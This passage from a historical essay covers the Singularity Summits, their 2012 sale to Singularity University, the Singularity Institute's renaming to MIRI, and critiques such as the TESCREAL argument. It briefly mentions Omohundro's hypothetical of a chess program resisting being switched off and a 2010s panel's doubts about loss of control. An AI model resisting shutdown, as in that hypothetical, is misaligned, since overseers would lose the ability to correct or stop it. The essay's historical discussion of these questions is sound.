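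The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested that researchers tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turn to nearer problems, including privacy, legal liability, machines that appear to have feelings, and criminals or hostile governments using AI to attack people. The biologists at Asilomar had met during a moratorium on their own research, whereas Horvitz and Selman reported that AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

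The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so that there would be fewer surprises. Some members also wanted "intelligence explosion" to be properly defined and the likelihood of its different kinds worked out. This was close to what the institute was trying to do, although the panel disagreed with the institute about the danger.

The interim summary says the researchers were comfortable but gives few of their reasons. It doesn't answer Good's argument or Omohundro's. Slow progress in the past was a reason to expect slow progress to continue, but weak evidence about what would happen once machines could do AI research. The panel's warnings about malicious software that learns have held up better than its confidence about control.

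The summits may have helped prompt the panel, though its report doesn't mention them. The report describes a sense of urgency among non-experts and gives Kurzweil's book and a film based on it as examples. The summits were part of the public excitement to which the panel responded, but far more people had read Kurzweil than had heard him speak at Stanford or San Jose.

The excitement peaked with a TIME cover story, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", in the issue dated 21 February 2011. The journalist Lev Grossman described the summit of August 2010, whose atmosphere he called "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". MIRI dates the article to 2010, probably because the summit took place that year.

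Grossman wrote mostly about Kurzweil, though he did mention that the institute wanted to make sure AI would be friendly. This was an awkward success for the institute. Millions of people saw that the subject had become respectable enough for the cover of TIME, but the cover was about humans becoming immortal in 34 years and had no warning that machines might kill them first.

### The sale and the new name

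Singularity University suited that message better. Kurzweil, Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize, and others had set it up in 2008 to teach leaders about fast-moving technologies (NASA, 2009). It rented space at NASA's research park near San Francisco, and Google was an early backer. In November 2012 it bought a news site, Singularity Hub, and on 6 December it bought the summit as well (Singularity University, 2012).

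The press release from Singularity University (2012) gave the terms of the sale but not the price. The university got the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute would choose a new name and help produce some later summits. The conference would expand to cover everything the university taught, including energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design, with AI and robotics as only one track.

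The same release quoted Muehlhauser as saying that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the institute was founded to study self-improving AI. Yudkowsky had tried to resolve the ambiguity in 2007 by sorting the meanings into three schools, but five years later the institute dropped the word.

The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) presented the sale to supporters as a step forward. It said the institute had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement and could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". According to the newsletter, the institute now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers, if it could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI.

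A later account makes the decision look less planned. According to MIRI, Singularity University made the offer, negotiations began in mid-2012, and the institute would have kept running the summit if the deal had fallen through. The institute was therefore selling a conference it was still willing to run, at a time when it wanted to do something else. The people who had made the summit work were also leaving. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) named Michael Vassar and Amy Willey as chiefly responsible for it. Vassar had moved to a company called Panacea Research, and Willey to Michigan.

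MIRI (2013) announced its new name at the end of January. Researchers the institute had consulted about various names said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's work can change. The institute chose "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", a deliberately bland name like those of university departments, to avoid putting off mathematicians. The old name had attracted people who were excited about the singularity.

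The Singularity Institute did turn toward technical research. In November 2012, while the sale was still under negotiation, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz and Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, spent a week in Berkeley on a mathematical problem about Friendly AI. The four thought they had produced the equivalent of one to three papers. The institute also gave Bill Hibbard a $1,000 prize for a paper on AI safety and made him a research associate. Hibbard had been one of its sharpest critics, and nine years earlier he had accused it of contempt for ordinary people. The summits, where he never spoke, had not brought him and the institute together, but technical papers did.

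There was no summit in 2013. Singularity University later held events around the world under the name SingularityU, but they were mainly about technology and business and did not bring back the summits' mix of inventors, philosophers and people predicting doom. Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering in the same month as the sale.

The two sides kept some links. Thiel gave MIRI another $250,000 in its 2013 fundraising year. When James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a book about the danger of AI, Kurzweil's website ran a review by Muehlhauser and Singularity Hub ran one by his colleague Louie Helm. According to MIRI, Helm's review led to at least 60 sales and Muehlhauser's to at least 20. But people no longer had to attend a conference that also covered immortality to hear about AI risk, and after 2013 most people who took up the subject found it through books, blogs or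 the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good.

### Immortality and investors' money

The association was harder to drop than the name. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that the promise of eternal life in software repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one and the faithful receive new bodies. He thought the promise was also useful because it brought money and prestige to robotics and AI research. His argument is a more careful version of the joke about the Rapture that reporters had repeated at the summits, since it explains how people benefit from using the religious pattern.

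In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader accusation in the journal First Monday against transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism and three related movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements share people, money and ideas, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that the race to build AGI grew out of this tradition, and that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI companies do now, such as exploiting workers and discriminating against minorities.

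In the same issue, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how AI safety became a field. Rich donors paid for forums, prizes and career advice, and the people who benefited went on to judge one another's work. The summits fit this description fairly well, since Thiel was a sponsor, a speaker and a major donor to the organiser.

James Hughes, who had argued for regulation at the 2007 summit, replied to an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument in a 2023 article with Eli Sennesh. They called the argument a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible aims, and said it overlooked left-wing futurists, who wanted governments to share out the benefits of technology. Hughes was a good example, a longtime transhumanist who had told an audience full of investors that robots should pay for a social wage.

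Gebru and Torres are right that the same people and money kept turning up. Thiel supported the institute, DeepMind and campaigns against ageing, and Tallinn has funded both safety research and companies that build AI. But people who share a donor can still want opposite things, and an account that treats the summits as one movement with one goal leaves out most of what the speakers said. Kurzweil wanted to speed up, McKibben wanted to stop, and Yudkowsky wanted to wait until someone could build superintelligent machines safely.

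The hope of immortality influenced the debate, probably in the wrong direction. Someone who expects a superintelligence to save him from death has a strong reason to want it soon. In Thiel's show of hands, far more people feared a delay than feared killer robots. The hope of immortality also gave serious researchers an excuse to ignore the rest of the programme. Tallinn's argument about advisers and agents doesn't depend on immortality, but the TIME cover might have put a computer scientist off before he heard it.

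The charge about eugenics matters less to the question of risk. If true, it is a good reason to examine what people in these movements say about intelligence and whose lives they value, but it isn't evidence about whether Omohundro's chess program would resist being switched off. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, reached similar fears by a different route and left Google in 2023 to speak about them freely.

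Critics often argue that warnings about superintelligence help investors by making AI products sound powerful. That may be true of warnings from companies that sell AI, but it is a poor explanation of MIRI's. Since 2024, MIRI has called for an international agreement to halt progress towards machines smarter than people, and such an agreement would cost investors a great deal of money.

In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Peter Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky as an example of the type, according to newspapers that obtained recordings.
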